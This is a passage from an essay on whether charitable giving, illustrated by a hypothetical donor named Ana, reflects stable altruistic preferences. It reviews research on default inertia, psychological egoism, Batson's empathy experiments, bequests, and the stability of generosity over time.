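People can also carry out a long-term plan without doing anything. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Of the employees hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, who had to sign up. Most of the new participants also kept the company's default contribution of 3% of their pay. Many of them were therefore saving each month according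 to the company's plan rather than one of their own.

Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi (2004) deliberately used inertia in *Save More Tomorrow*. They invited employees at a manufacturing company to agree in advance to save part of each future pay rise. Of those invited, 78% accepted, and 80% of these were still in the programme after their fourth rise. Their average savings rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia report a similar later finding by Anna Breman, that monthly charitable donors were more willing to increase their donations if the increase would start later.

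Four in five of these employees stayed, though they could leave whenever they liked. This does not necessarily mean that they had wanted to save all along and only needed help starting, because leaving took some effort and staying took none. Suppose that Ana has become slightly disappointed with her charity, and now values what it does with each $500 she gives at only $490. Every payment leaves her $10 worse off by her own standards. To cancel, she would have to make an awkward phone call. She would pay $30 today to avoid making the call today, but only $15 today to avoid making it next month.

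If she expects to call next month, waiting costs her $10 for one more payment and $15 for the call, or $25 in all. That is less than the $30 cost of calling now, so she waits. A month later the same reasoning applies, and she waits again. After ten years, she has made 120 payments she would rather not have made and lost $1,200 by her own reckoning, to avoid a $30 phone call. Her bank statements are the same as those of a woman who has resolved to pay every month.

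A long record therefore becomes more informative when something interrupts it. A job change interrupts retirement saving, because a person who leaves a company also leaves its plan and can often take the money out. James Choi and colleagues (2024) accounted for such interruptions in *Smaller than We Thought?*, a study of nine American retirement plans. Many employees left their jobs within a few years, and a large part of their savings was withdrawn when they did. Many also refused the automatic increases, and only 40% accepted the first one on schedule.

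After accounting for all this, Choi and colleagues estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income, and automatic increases by another 0.3%. Part of the shortfall is unrelated to weak wishes, since someone who loses her job may badly need her savings. But high participation while people stay in one job greatly overstates how much they keep saving after the arrangement ends.

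Not every unexamined payment is mere inertia, though. Bratman's planner also leaves settled questions alone, for good reasons. If Ana decided carefully ten years ago and has had no cause to reconsider, her lack of attention may be part of how she carries out her decision. A lapsed standing order would help distinguish inertia from commitment, because she would have to decide again whether to renew it. That decision would be better evidence of what she wants now than the dozens of automatic payments before it.

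## Could all of it be for the agent's own satisfaction?

Suppose Ana's standing order lapses, and she sets it up again the same evening without telling anyone. She isn't paying out of inertia, and she probably isn't paying to impress her friends. But a cynic could still say she did it for her own sake, because she would have felt bad if the payments had stopped. Psychological egoism is the view that every intentional act is ultimately for the agent's own good, even keeping a pledge that requires great sacrifice. Hobbes wrote that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*).

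An egoist can accept that Ana wants fewer people to die of malaria, but will say that this desire is instrumental, meaning that she wants it only as a means to something else she wants. In the same way, someone who wants an espresso may want to walk to Main Street only because the best espresso bar is there. A desire that serves no further desire is ultimate. Hedonists, the best-known egoists, think that people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain.

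Egoism is a substantial claim only if Ana's "own good" is narrower than getting whatever she wants. Some philosophers think a person's life goes better whenever she gets what she prefers. In its simplest form, this theory implies that a fall in malaria deaths benefits Ana just because she wanted it, even if she never hears of it. Egoism would then be true by definition, like the "definitional egoism" that Sen complained about. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, note that the preferences behind a gift to charity don't intuitively concern the giver's own well-being. They think the theory should count only self-regarding preferences. That restriction leaves open whether Ana has any other kind.

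### Wanting comes before satisfaction

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, gave the classic reply to egoism in 1726. He pointed out that people usually get satisfaction only by wanting something other than satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who benefits from playing hockey but would not if she had no desire to play.

Joel Feinberg used the same idea in 1958 to answer a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln stopped his coach to save some piglets from drowning, then told his companion that he had acted selfishly, because he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day. Feinberg replied that Lincoln would have kept his peace of mind if he had not cared about the animals. Similarly, if nothing about Ana's payments mattered to her, she would not be upset when they ended.

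*Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) distinguishes the claim that reaching a goal always brings pleasure from the claim that people always act for the sake of pleasure. The first could be true even if Ana's ultimate goal is to protect other people. This defeats a popular argument for egoism, because even if people always get pleasure from helping, it doesn't follow that they help for the pleasure.

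But Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argue in *Unto Others* (1998) that Butler's reply does not refute egoism. It shows that Ana's desire for fewer deaths comes before her pleasure when deaths fall, but it doesn't show why she has the desire. She may have it because she has found that it leads to pleasure. Similarly, a hockey player has to care about winning to enjoy the game, yet she may have taken it up for fun and be ready to quit when the fun stops. Some pleasures don't need an earlier desire, such as the unexpected smell of bread from a bakery.

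Sober and Wilson themselves reject egoism, but on evolutionary grounds. Natural selection favours parents who look after their children. A parent who cared only about her own feelings would do this reliably only if a threat to her child always upset her and she always believed that helping would make her feel better. A parent who wanted her child to be safe would not depend on either condition. The philosopher Stephen Stich has replied that evolution could have made the necessary beliefs so firm that they hardly ever fail. The argument is also strongest for parents, and Ana is not related to the people who use the nets.

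Egoism could also be false even if Ana cares about no one. Butler observed that a person who wants revenge wants someone else to suffer, which is neither a selfish goal nor a kind one. Stich and colleagues find it hard to classify the desire to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering as either self-interested or altruistic. So evidence against egoism may not be evidence of a preference about the world.

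### Helping when it is easy to leave

To find out which of two goals is ultimate, a researcher can again change the circumstances so that people can reach one without the other. C. Daniel Batson spent decades applying this method to helping. His hypothesis is that empathy, meaning feelings such as compassion and tenderness towards someone in need, produces an ultimate desire to help that person. An egoist can agree that empathy makes people help but say that they help to end their own discomfort. If so, they should be just as willing to leave when leaving would also end it.

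In 1981 Batson and colleagues showed 44 students a recording of an actor, "Elaine", pretending to receive electric shocks while she worked on a task. The researchers presented the recording as live television. Elaine seemed distressed and said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student to take her place. To vary empathy, the researchers gave students a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine's values and interests were either very like or very unlike their own. They also told some students that they could leave if they refused, and others that they would have to keep watching.

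| Share who offered to take the shocks | Elaine seemed unlike them (low empathy) | Elaine seemed like them (high empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Could leave at once | 18% | 91% |
| Had to go on watching | 64% | 82% |

When students could easily leave, only two of the 11 who felt little in common with Elaine stayed to help, as the egoist predicts, but ten of the 11 others did. The groups were small, but this is a large difference. Later experiments gave the same pattern, except for one in which the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful". In that experiment, even students who felt empathy tended to leave if they could. They could still have had an ultimate desire to help, but a stronger desire to avoid severe pain.

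The argument has an obvious gap, because a student who leaves the room may expect to go on thinking about Elaine, and the more she sympathises, the longer she may expect it to last. Taking the shocks could then be the only way to stop feeling bad. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by also varying how easily participants thought they could forget the person in need. Even among participants who expected to forget easily, those who felt empathy helped more than those who didn't.

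Batson and colleagues tested another egoistic explanation, fear of disapproval, by having students read notes from Janet, a lonely student hoping to make a friend. Students who imagined how Janet felt offered to spend more time with her than students who read the notes objectively, even when nobody would know if they refused. But McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated this experiment with 280 undergraduates and found that neither secrecy nor the instruction to imagine Janet's feelings significantly changed how much people helped. Those who felt more empathy did help more, but perhaps some people are more inclined both to feel empathy and to help. So the link between empathy and helping seems secure, but there is weaker evidence that asking people to imagine someone's feelings makes them help more.

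### Oneness

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) proposed that people help those they feel close to because they see part of themselves in those people. If Ana sees part of herself in her sister, helping her sister is not entirely selfless.

The researchers asked 90 students to imagine that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative had just lost their home. The students said how much they would help, from doing nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free. They also rated their empathy for the person and their sense of "oneness" with them, which they showed by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and saying how readily they would use the word "we". Empathy predicted helping, but not significantly once the researchers controlled for oneness, whereas oneness still predicted helping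 strongly after they controlled for empathy. They found the same in two further studies, including one where the person had died and left two children without a home.

This probably doesn't make the helping selfish. A woman who picks two overlapping circles to describe herself and her sister doesn't believe that they are the same person, and Cialdini and colleagues say that people don't confuse their own bodies or circumstances with someone else's. The questions may just measure how close the relationship is, which the researchers had varied. Also, the students only said what they would do. Batson and colleagues replied with two experiments that they thought avoided such problems, and again found that empathy mattered.

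Oneness is even less likely to explain gifts to strangers. Students who imagined the orphaned children of a near stranger rated their oneness with that person at only 1.9 out of 7. Yet the help they offered averaged about the same, on the researchers' scale, as giving $25 to a fund for the children.

A better objection to Batson's whole strategy, from Cialdini and colleagues, is that he ruled out selfish motives one at a time, in different experiments, so people might have helped Elaine to avoid guilt and Janet to avoid disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that secrecy can't remove every selfish motive, since many people believe that God sees what they do and may punish them for failing to help. It also argues that Batson has hardly begun to rule out motives that are neither selfish nor altruistic, such as a desire to follow a rule for its own sake, or habits that past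 rewards have created.

Batson's experiments make the simplest egoistic explanations hard to believe, at least for people who feel strong empathy for someone in front of them. Ana, by contrast, may feel little empathy when the bank sends out her $500, and a rule about keeping her word would explain the payment without any selfish motive. That explanation is a bigger challenge than egoism to the claim that she cares about malaria.

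### Reward in the brain

Brain scans might settle whether donors give only for their own satisfaction. Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007) tried this approach in *Neural responses to taxation and voluntary giving reveal motives for charitable donations*. They gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while showing them proposals to move some of the money to a food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could accept or refuse the others.

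Brain areas that process rewards, such as money or food, became active even when a compulsory transfer went to the food bank. Women who responded more strongly to the food bank's gains also gave more when they had a choice. The response was stronger when the transfer was voluntary, partly because people accept the transfers they like best, but Harbaugh and colleagues found that this did not account for the whole difference. They concluded that both pure altruism and warm glow matter.

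The response to compulsory transfers is evidence against explaining all of the women's giving by act-centred preferences or image concern, though it is not strong evidence with only 19 people. A woman who pays a tax has not done anything generous, so she can't be enjoying her own generosity or how it reflects on her. Something about the food bank having more money seems to please her.

If a donor's brain registers a reward when hungry people get food, that is no evidence against hedonism. We would expect this response whether she wants them to have food or wants only the pleasure she gets from their having it. Batson and Shaw's distinction between pleasure as a result and pleasure as a goal applies to brain scans as well as smiles. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to let her choose between getting the pleasure without hungry people being fed and having them fed without getting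 the pleasure.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick described something close to the first offer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. Once plugged in, you would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not remember plugging in. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not just feel as though they had. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, also lists refusing a blissful machine among cases where what people prefer differs from what would make them feel best.

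Even if everybody refused to plug into Nozick's experience machine, that would not show that they cared about others. Nozick stipulated that other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after them. He explained the refusal by saying that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. That also fits act-centred preferences, which are about what the agent herself does, such as writing a novel.

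The refusals may not even show that people value reality. Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people refused because they were attached to the life they already had, so he reversed the story. He told students to imagine that they had been living in a machine by mistake and could now leave. 46% wanted to stay when he said nothing about their real lives, 87% when they were really in a maximum-security prison, and half even when they were really rich artists in Monaco.

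Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of students refused a machine much like Nozick's. But when he asked them to choose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent half his life in one, they split about evenly. Attachment to the familiar seems to explain much of the usual refusal. It can't explain why about half of De Brigard's students would leave the only life they remembered for one they knew nothing about. Some may have been curious or wanted to find their real families. Those who chose to stay may have been loyal to the people they thought they knew, so they weren't necessarily hedonists either.

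A different choice would reveal more about Ana. Suppose she must choose between two outcomes, and will forget having chosen. In the first, her charity fails, but she believes for the rest of her life that it is thriving. In the second, it saves a hundred more people, but she believes that it has failed. If all she ultimately wants is to feel good, she should choose the first.

If she chooses to save the people, a hedonist can reply that she did so to get rid of the unpleasant thought of abandoning them. Sober and Wilson think that a hedonist can explain refusals of Nozick's machine in this way. But a few moments of discomfort would then have to outweigh years of believing that her work had come to nothing. Someone that shortsighted would never accept brief pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later. Butler would also have asked why the thought upset her so much if she didn't care about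 the people.

### Money left to charity

Nobody can make Ana's imaginary choice, but people regularly arrange for things to happen after they die. Ana might leave the charity $100,000 in her will. She won't be alive to feel any satisfaction when the charity buys nets with it, or to know whether it does. So a bequest looks like good evidence that she cares about something beyond her own experience.

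However, Ana may not have meant to leave so much. People who don't know how long they will live, or whether they will need a nursing home, have a reason to keep extra money. If Ana saves enough to live to 95 and dies at 80, she leaves fifteen years' worth of savings, and the amount mainly reflects how cautious she was.

Whether people buy annuities, which pay an income until death, helps distinguish caution from a wish to leave a bequest. A retired woman who worries only about outliving her money should find an annuity attractive, because the savings she gives up would be no use to her after her death. If she also wants to leave money to someone, she has a reason to keep her savings. Lee Lockwood (2018) argued in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* that American retirees' low demand for annuities and insurance against nursing-home costs suggests that many want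 to leave bequests. But people may also avoid annuities because they are expensive or hard to understand, and many of those who want to leave bequests presumably have their children in mind.

Caution explains why money is left over, but not why Ana names a malaria charity in her will instead of a cousin. That choice shows a preference between two uses of the money. However, the bequest requires less sacrifice than her monthly $500, since it takes away nothing she could have enjoyed herself.

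Whether people leave money to charity in their wills is also easy to influence. In a British trial reported by the Behavioural Insights Team in *Applying Behavioural Insights to Charitable Giving* (2013), about 5% of people making a will by telephone included a charity when nobody suggested it. About 10% did when the will-writer asked whether they would like to, and about 15% did when the will-writer said that many customers left money to charity and asked which causes they were passionate about. Some of these people may have cared about a cause for years without thinking of their wills, and others may have just wanted to give a decent answer, but the gift would look the same in the will.

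Ana may also want people to remember her. Donors who ask a university to put their name on a building clearly hope for this, and it would explain why someone gives to an institution that will last. Wanting to be remembered is an odd motive for a hedonist, because Ana will not enjoy being remembered any more than she will enjoy the nets. She may enjoy looking forward to it now, but by Butler's argument that is probably because she wants it to happen. Her wish is therefore evidence against hedonism, but it concerns her reputation and so isn't a preference about the world. An anonymous bequest would be better evidence of a preference about the world, though she could still enjoy thinking about it while she was alive.

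### The world after one's death

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler tries to show how much people care about what happens after they die. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people. He asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live a long life and die peacefully, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days later. Scheffler thinks that most people would be horrified, and that many would lose interest in what they were doing. There would be little point in starting research on a cure for cancer that might take a century, and even writing a novel might seem less worthwhile.

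The asteroid would kill your friends and perhaps your children, so the horror might just be concern for people you love. Scheffler therefore considers a second case, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but the last people die of old age. He expects this would also fill people with despair. He concludes that the existence of future strangers matters to us more than we realise, and in some ways more than our own survival.

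This is a conjecture about how people would react. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt disagreed, replying that plenty of things, such as music and friendship, would still matter to people who knew they were among the last. If Scheffler is right, though, his cases are strong evidence against the view that people care only about their own experiences. A hedonist could say that the news would make people miserable while they were alive, but would have to explain why it upset them.

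It is harder to tell whether such people would be grieving for humanity or for their own projects, especially in the second case, because it has no victims in the ordinary sense. A cancer researcher might despair because people will not get the cure, or because her life's work will have led nowhere. Even despair over her work may depend on caring about others, since the work loses its point only because its point was to help them. This is less clear for a novelist who wants readers in two hundred years. He needs future people as an audience, and he might not be much comforted to hear that humanity would flourish but never read him.

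One could separate a writer's concern for the world from his concern for his own place in it by asking which of two futures he would choose. In the first, people live well for thousands of years and forget everything he did. In the second, humanity dies out a century after his death, but its last members treasure his books. If he chooses the first, he cares more about the world.

The asteroid case is a test of Ana's motives. Suppose she is 40 and will die at 80. A three-year-old whom her nets save this year would live to 43 before the asteroid struck. The nets would still do a great deal of good, though less than they would without the asteroid, so someone who wanted to protect people from malaria would have a strong reason to keep paying for them. If Ana stopped because nothing she achieved would last, she would have been giving at least partly to achieve something lasting.

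## Are altruistic preferences stable across years and settings?

Even if Ana does want fewer people to die of malaria, she may have wanted it for only some of the ten years she has been donating, because her pledge and standing order would have kept the payments going in the other years. To test whether generosity lasts, researchers give the same people several separate chances to be generous, months or years apart.

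These studies usually report the correlation between people's first and second gifts, a number between −1 and 1. If it is 1, the people who gave more than average the first time gave more than average the second time, in exact proportion. If it is 0, the first gift doesn't help predict the second. A correlation doesn't reflect changes that everyone shares. It would still be 1 if everybody halved their gifts, so we also need to look at average gifts.

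### A bridge in Vietnam

Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2012, *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time*) followed about 200 households in a Mekong delta hamlet through four chances to contribute.

- In 2005 the hamlet council sent people from door to door to collect money for a bridge. They carried a list of what the neighbours had given. 46% of households gave nothing.
- In 2009 an outside organisation gave each household 400,000 dong, about $20, which it could keep or privately put towards a better bridge. Only 2% put in nothing.
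- In 2010 the council asked most households to help build the road to the new bridge. Of those it asked, 71% did no work.
- In 2011 each household received 200,000 dong for a game that had nothing to do with the bridge. The researchers doubled whatever the households put into a common pot and divided it equally among them all. 5% put in nothing.

A household that put 100 dong into the pot in 2011 got only about one dong of it back, so self-interest can't explain why the average household put in more than half its money.

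The correlations between the four occasions ranged from 0.14 to 0.37, and the one between 2005 and 2011 was 0.20. Some households had a selfish reason to contribute to the bridge because they used it. Allowing for this made little difference, except that the weak correlation between the labour and the game nearly disappeared.

The strongest correlation was between the money households gave in 2005 and the labour they gave in 2010. These were the two occasions when households gave up something of their own and their neighbours could find out. Carlsson and colleagues suspect that some people are consistently more sensitive to social pressure. If so, part of what lasted was concern about how they looked to others. The correlation of 0.28 between contributions in 2009 and 2011, which were private, is better evidence of a lasting wish to help.

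How many households gave depended much more on the circumstances than these correlations might suggest. Nearly everyone contributed when the money was a gift from outsiders, but most did not when the council wanted a day's work.

### Why steady people can look erratic

Carlsson and colleagues point out that people whose preferences never change can produce a correlation even lower than 0.20. Suppose half of a population never gives to charity and the other half gives to one appeal in five. The correlation between gifts to two different charities is then only 0.11, because even the people who give turn down most appeals.

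The same thing happens whenever a single gift is an imperfect measure of how generous someone is. Suppose each person has a fixed inclination to give, but her gift on a particular day differs from it because she was in a hurry, misread the instructions or had just paid a large bill. If inclinations have a standard deviation of $2 across people, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of $3, the correlation between gifts on two days is

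2² / (2² + 3²) = 4/13 ≈ 0.31.

Nobody's inclination has changed, but the noise has lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.31. If the researcher instead averages four gifts from each period, the variance of the noise falls from 9 to 2.25, and the correlation rises to 4/6.25, or 0.64.

People who remember doing something good sometimes feel entitled to be selfish, which psychologists call moral licensing. This can also lower the correlation between two tests of altruism, because people with stable preferences will look inconsistent if it happens between two tests in the same week. The shortest gap between tests in Vietnam was about seven months, which was presumably long enough to avoid most of this effect.

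### A university class

To tell noise from real change, we need to know how consistent a measure is over a period too short for preferences to change. Eckel, Sinha and Wilson (2023) provide such a comparison in *The evolution of preferences and charitable giving*. They followed students who entered Rice University in Texas in 2016, 198 of whom completed every relevant round. The students divided $20 between themselves and another student before they arrived, again near the end of their degree in March 2020, and again in July 2021.

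The correlation was 0.28 between 2016 and 2020, and 0.56 between 2020 and 2021. In the 2021 session, each student also made a second, nearly identical decision about a new student instead of a classmate. The correlation between these two decisions was only 0.67.

If a perfectly stable class could show a correlation of at most about 0.67, then 0.56 is 84% of the maximum and 0.28 is 42%. This suggests that the students' ranking hardly changed in the 16 months around graduation, but changed a good deal while they were at university. The calculation is rough because the true maximum may be higher, if some students really felt differently about new students and classmates, or lower, if some just repeated their first answer.

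The average gift also fell, from $8.44 in 2016 to $6.37 in 2020 and $6.20 in 2021, and the share who gave nothing rose from 10% to 30%. Students who entered in later years became less generous too, so those who entered in 2016 were not unusual. Eckel and colleagues had kept part of the class out of the study until March 2020. These students gave an average of $7.31 then, which is between the other students' averages for 2016 and 2020. Some of the decline may therefore come from taking part in so many experiments, though the difference between the two groups in 2020 could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

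### Stable groups, unstable members

Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012), in *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, had 72 people play the same game three times over five months. In groups of four, each person had 20 tokens to keep or put in a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 but cost the contributor 0.6. Participants filled in a table showing what they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, so their answers did not depend on how generous they expected the others to be.

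The researchers called people conditional cooperators if they contributed more when others did, and free riders if they never contributed. Conditional cooperators made up 58% of participants the first time, 60% the second and 56% the third. Although these shares were steady, only half of the 68 people who played all three times stayed in the same category throughout. About 22% would have done so if everyone had drawn a new category at random each time. More than half of the original free riders left that category within two and a half months, and most of those who left became conditional cooperators.

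A charity could therefore forecast next year's total from this year's total and still be wrong about many of its donors.

But much of this movement may be noise. Volk and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Muller and others in which 60 people played a similar game five times in one session. About 67% kept their category from one game to the next, almost the same as the 66% who did so over two and a half months in Volk's study. If people change category as often within one session as over months, most of the changes probably don't reflect a change in what they care about, although some players in the single session may have been learning how the game worked.

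Consistent choices can be selfish. Volk and colleagues also describe a study of repeated games by Brosig and others, in which 43% of participants made the same choice in all three rounds, and all of these participants chose selfishly.

### Trust is not generosity

Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, studied villagers in Paraguay between 2002 and 2010 and found that answers to survey questions were much steadier than choices in games. Villagers' answers about how many people in the village could be trusted had a correlation of 0.53 between 2007 and 2009 and 0.44 between 2002 and 2010, though only 0.14 between 2002 and 2007. Villagers played four versions of the dictator game in both 2007 and 2009, and the correlations between their choices in the two years ranged from −0.12 to 0.14.

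These last figures come from only 33 to 41 people. The correlation for the anonymous version was −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.21, so the result is compatible with the correlation of 0.20 that Carlsson and colleagues found over six years in Vietnam.

The villagers, who typically had five years of schooling, also seem to have found the experiments confusing. In 2009, 27% said they would rather have 50,000 guaraníes for certain than an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, even though the second option could not leave them worse off. That question was about risk, but similar confusion in the dictator games would have lowered the correlations there too.

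The steadier survey answers mostly concern things other than generosity. For example, when people say how many villagers they trust, they are largely reporting a belief about others. One man gave everything to his partner in a game in 2002 and got nothing back. Five years later he told one of the researchers that he had learned his lesson. He might have cared about his neighbours as much as before but expected less from them.

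Castillo and Hernandez (2025), in *Persistence of Individual and Social Preferences in Rural Settings*, show how much such beliefs can change. They surveyed 1,262 farming households in Guatemala every year from 2019 to 2022. Average distrust of other people, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 2.99 before the COVID-19 pandemic to about 3.5 and stayed there. By 2022, the average score for believing that others would not help had risen by 17%. Interviewers visited the households in 2019 and phoned them in later years, which may account for some of the change.

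Castillo and Hernandez call these measures social preferences, but neither question was about what the respondent would do for anyone else. They also report averages rather than individual correlations, so the most trusting households in 2019 may still have been the most trusting in 2022. Trust can still affect what people give. A villager who has lost faith in her neighbours may stop contributing to shared projects without caring any less about them, just as Tony did not contribute to the Christmas fair because he thought nobody else would.

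### From games to gifts

The Rice students could also donate to relief for bush fires in Australia and for COVID-19 in the United States and India. Their gifts to other students in the various rounds correlated with these donations at 0.12 to 0.41, while the donations correlated with one another at 0.46 to 0.53. So a gift to one charity predicted a gift to another better than a gift to a student did.

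Eckel and colleagues take this as evidence of a "giving type", an idea from earlier work by Angela de Oliveira, Rachel Croson and Catherine Eckel. In that work, people who contributed more in one experimental task tended to contribute more in others, and also reported donating and volunteering more in ordinary life. But the Rice students made all three donations in the same researchers' studies, with money the researchers provided, so some of them may have been consistently generous in experiments without being generous elsewhere.

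Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier compared students' gifts to two social funds in an experiment with their charitable giving outside it. Carlsson and colleagues describe the correlation as positive but relatively weak. They also cite a study by Laury and Taylor in which some laboratory measures of altruism were negatively related to gifts to a charity. In 2019, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez had the same people play several games and concluded that the games poorly explained both how those people behaved in the field and how they said they had behaved in the past.

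Noise also lowers these correlations, since a single choice in a game and a single gift outside it are both imperfect measures. In a later study, Xinghua Wang and Navarro-Martinez had people play games on several occasions and recorded their everyday helpful acts for two weeks. One game predicted one act poorly, but combining many of each improved the prediction substantially, as expected from the arithmetic above. Asking people directly may be an easier way to improve prediction. At Rice, a single survey question about whether students gave a lot to others predicted donations almost as well as the dictator game did.

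But even a perfectly precise game could fail to predict donations, because it may measure the wrong preference. A Rice student dividing $20 is sharing it with another Rice student, who is probably no poorer than she is. If Ana were in her place and cared only about malaria, she would keep the whole $20 and send it to her charity. She would look selfish in the game and generous outside it, though one unchanging preference about the world explains both choices. The dictator games in which people could also take money showed the opposite problem, because people's generosity depended on what other options they had.

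Stability may also depend on whom people are helping. *Ingroup favoritism is not time-stable*, a 2025 working paper, reports that the tendency to favour one's own group does not last, and calls for more research into the situations that bring it out. If so, a donor who prefers local causes this year may not have a settled preference for helping her neighbours.

### Fixed types and habits

Even after accounting for noise, a researcher may find that this year's donors are very likely to give next year. They may differ from non-donors in some lasting way, or giving once may make people more likely to give again. Two hypothetical populations illustrate these explanations. In population A, half of the people give with probability 0.9 every year and the other half with probability 0.1, whatever they did the year before. In population B, everyone gives with probability 0.82 after a year in which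 they gave and 0.18 after a year in which they did not. About half of each population gives in any year.

| | A: fixed types | B: habit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one year's donors who give the next year | 82% | 82% |
| Correlation between giving in one year and the next | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Share who give again after giving one year and stopping the next | 50% | 18% |
| Share of one year's donors who give ten years later | 82% | 51% |
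| Effect of getting a non-donor to give once on the chance that she gives the next year | None | Rises from 18% to 82% |

Two years of records are not enough to tell the populations apart. In A, a person who gave and then stopped is equally likely to be a generous person who missed a year (0.9 × 0.1) or an ungenerous person who happened to give once (0.1 × 0.9), so the chance that she gives the next year is 0.5. In B, that chance depends only on the fact that she did not give in the most recent year.

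The contrast is even greater for someone with a long record. If Ana decided afresh each year, gave for ten years and then missed one, she would give again with probability 0.90 in A, because she is almost certainly one of the generous people. In B the probability would still be 0.18, because her ten years of giving would not affect it.

The people in A have stable preferences of some kind, though not necessarily about the world. In B, a lost job or a lost letter could stop a regular donor from giving for years.

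Real populations are probably mixtures of the two. Twin studies suggest that people differ in lasting ways. Cesarini and others estimated that genes account for about 20% of the differences in what people give in dictator games, though Carlsson and colleagues rightly note that this does not measure how steady each person is. The correlations from Vietnam don't clearly shrink as the gap between occasions grows, which also looks more like A than B. But the four occasions differed so much that this is only weak evidence.

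Records of people who stop and start don't settle the question either. If people's fondness for a charity slowly rises and falls for reasons unrelated to their giving, those who have recently stopped will be less likely to give again, just as in B, even though no habit is at work. A better test would be to get some people to give once for a reason unrelated to how much they care, and see whether they give more later. This would have no later effect in A, but in B it would raise the chance of giving by 64 percentage points the next year, 41 the year after and 26 the year after that.

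### Getting people to give once

Meer (2009), in *The Habit of Giving*, looked for such accidental reasons in the records of 8,120 graduates of an American university. Of those who gave in each of the first five years after graduating, 94% gave at least once from the twentieth year onwards, compared with 64% of the others. Graduates who love the university would produce this difference even if giving did not become a habit.

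Meer therefore used two events that might prompt a young graduate to give: her former sports team winning its championship, and her first-year roommate collecting for the university. If these events raise early gifts, and the people they prompted to give also give more decades later, habit is a likely explanation. Meer found strong evidence of this. Giving regularly mattered, not the amount given. But the argument works only if the events have no other lasting effect. A championship might leave someone permanently fonder of the university, and a roommate who asked for money early on may still be a friend decades later.

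*Oops!... I Did It Again* (Bruhin, Goette and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,400 people on Zurich's blood donor register who had not come to a blood drive for at least a year, though the service kept inviting them every six months. The researchers telephoned some of them, chosen at random, and asked them to come in two days' time. The call raised the share who donated by 18 to 26 percentage points, depending on the estimation method. Without another call, the people who had been telephoned were still 8 to 17 points more likely to donate six months later, and 5 to 13 points more likely after a year.

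The call itself might have left people with a lasting sense of duty, whether or not they went. To check, the researchers also looked at heavy rain, which keeps some people away from a blood drive but should not change how they feel about donating six months later. If the call had changed motivation directly, its later effect, relative to the donations it produced on the day, would have differed from that of rain. The two estimates were similar. Bruhin and colleagues conclude that donating itself makes people more likely to donate again, by about 48 percentage points at the next drive. An initial rise of 18 points therefore shrinks to about 9 points after six months and 4 after a year, the same pattern as in population B.

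This is the most convincing evidence of habit in real giving, but it comes from people who had stopped donating, and regular donors may be different. Other researchers have paid people to give blood and found no lasting increase in donations once the payments stopped. The word "habit" also covers several motives. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that people may keep donating to stay consistent with their view of themselves, which would make the habit a form of image concern.

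The effect can also appear quickly. In a laboratory experiment by Heger and Slonim, *Altruism begets altruism*, giving was the default in the first round but not in the second. People who gave in the first round because of the default became 40 percentage points more likely to give in the second.

*Dynamic Charitable Giving* (Grunewald, Oslislo and colleagues, 2026) studied donors more like Ana, using records of 7.6 million payments from more than 127,000 regular donors to a charity in Germany. The charity sometimes asked them for an extra one-time gift and sometimes to increase their regular payments. A request for an increase raised the average monthly payment by 19 cents, but the effect was about a third smaller when a one-time appeal had arrived one to four months earlier.

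That average combines two opposite responses. Compared with donors who had not received the one-time appeal, those who had given to it then raised their regular payments by nearly four times as much, while those who had ignored it raised theirs by less than half as much. Grunewald and colleagues infer that either choice, giving or refusing, makes people more likely to repeat it.

Keener donors are more likely to answer any letter, so fixed types could explain the same pattern. Grunewald and colleagues reply that the groups' payments had followed the same path before the one-time appeal. This is fairly weak evidence, since people rarely change a standing payment unless someone asks them to, and keen and reluctant donors could have looked alike until then. Their stronger reply is that donors who had ignored the appeal were less willing to increase their payments only for a while. After about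 90 days they were as willing as donors who had never received it, and fixed reluctance would not have worn off in three months. But the greater willingness of those who had answered the appeal did not fade in the four months the researchers examined, as we would expect if they had been the keener donors all along.

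## What if the agent's values change, or the commitment changes them?

If giving once makes people more likely to give again, Ana's pledge may have changed what she wants. Her wants may also have changed over time, despite the pledge. Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) includes a story about this second kind of change, and philosophers have argued over the story ever since.

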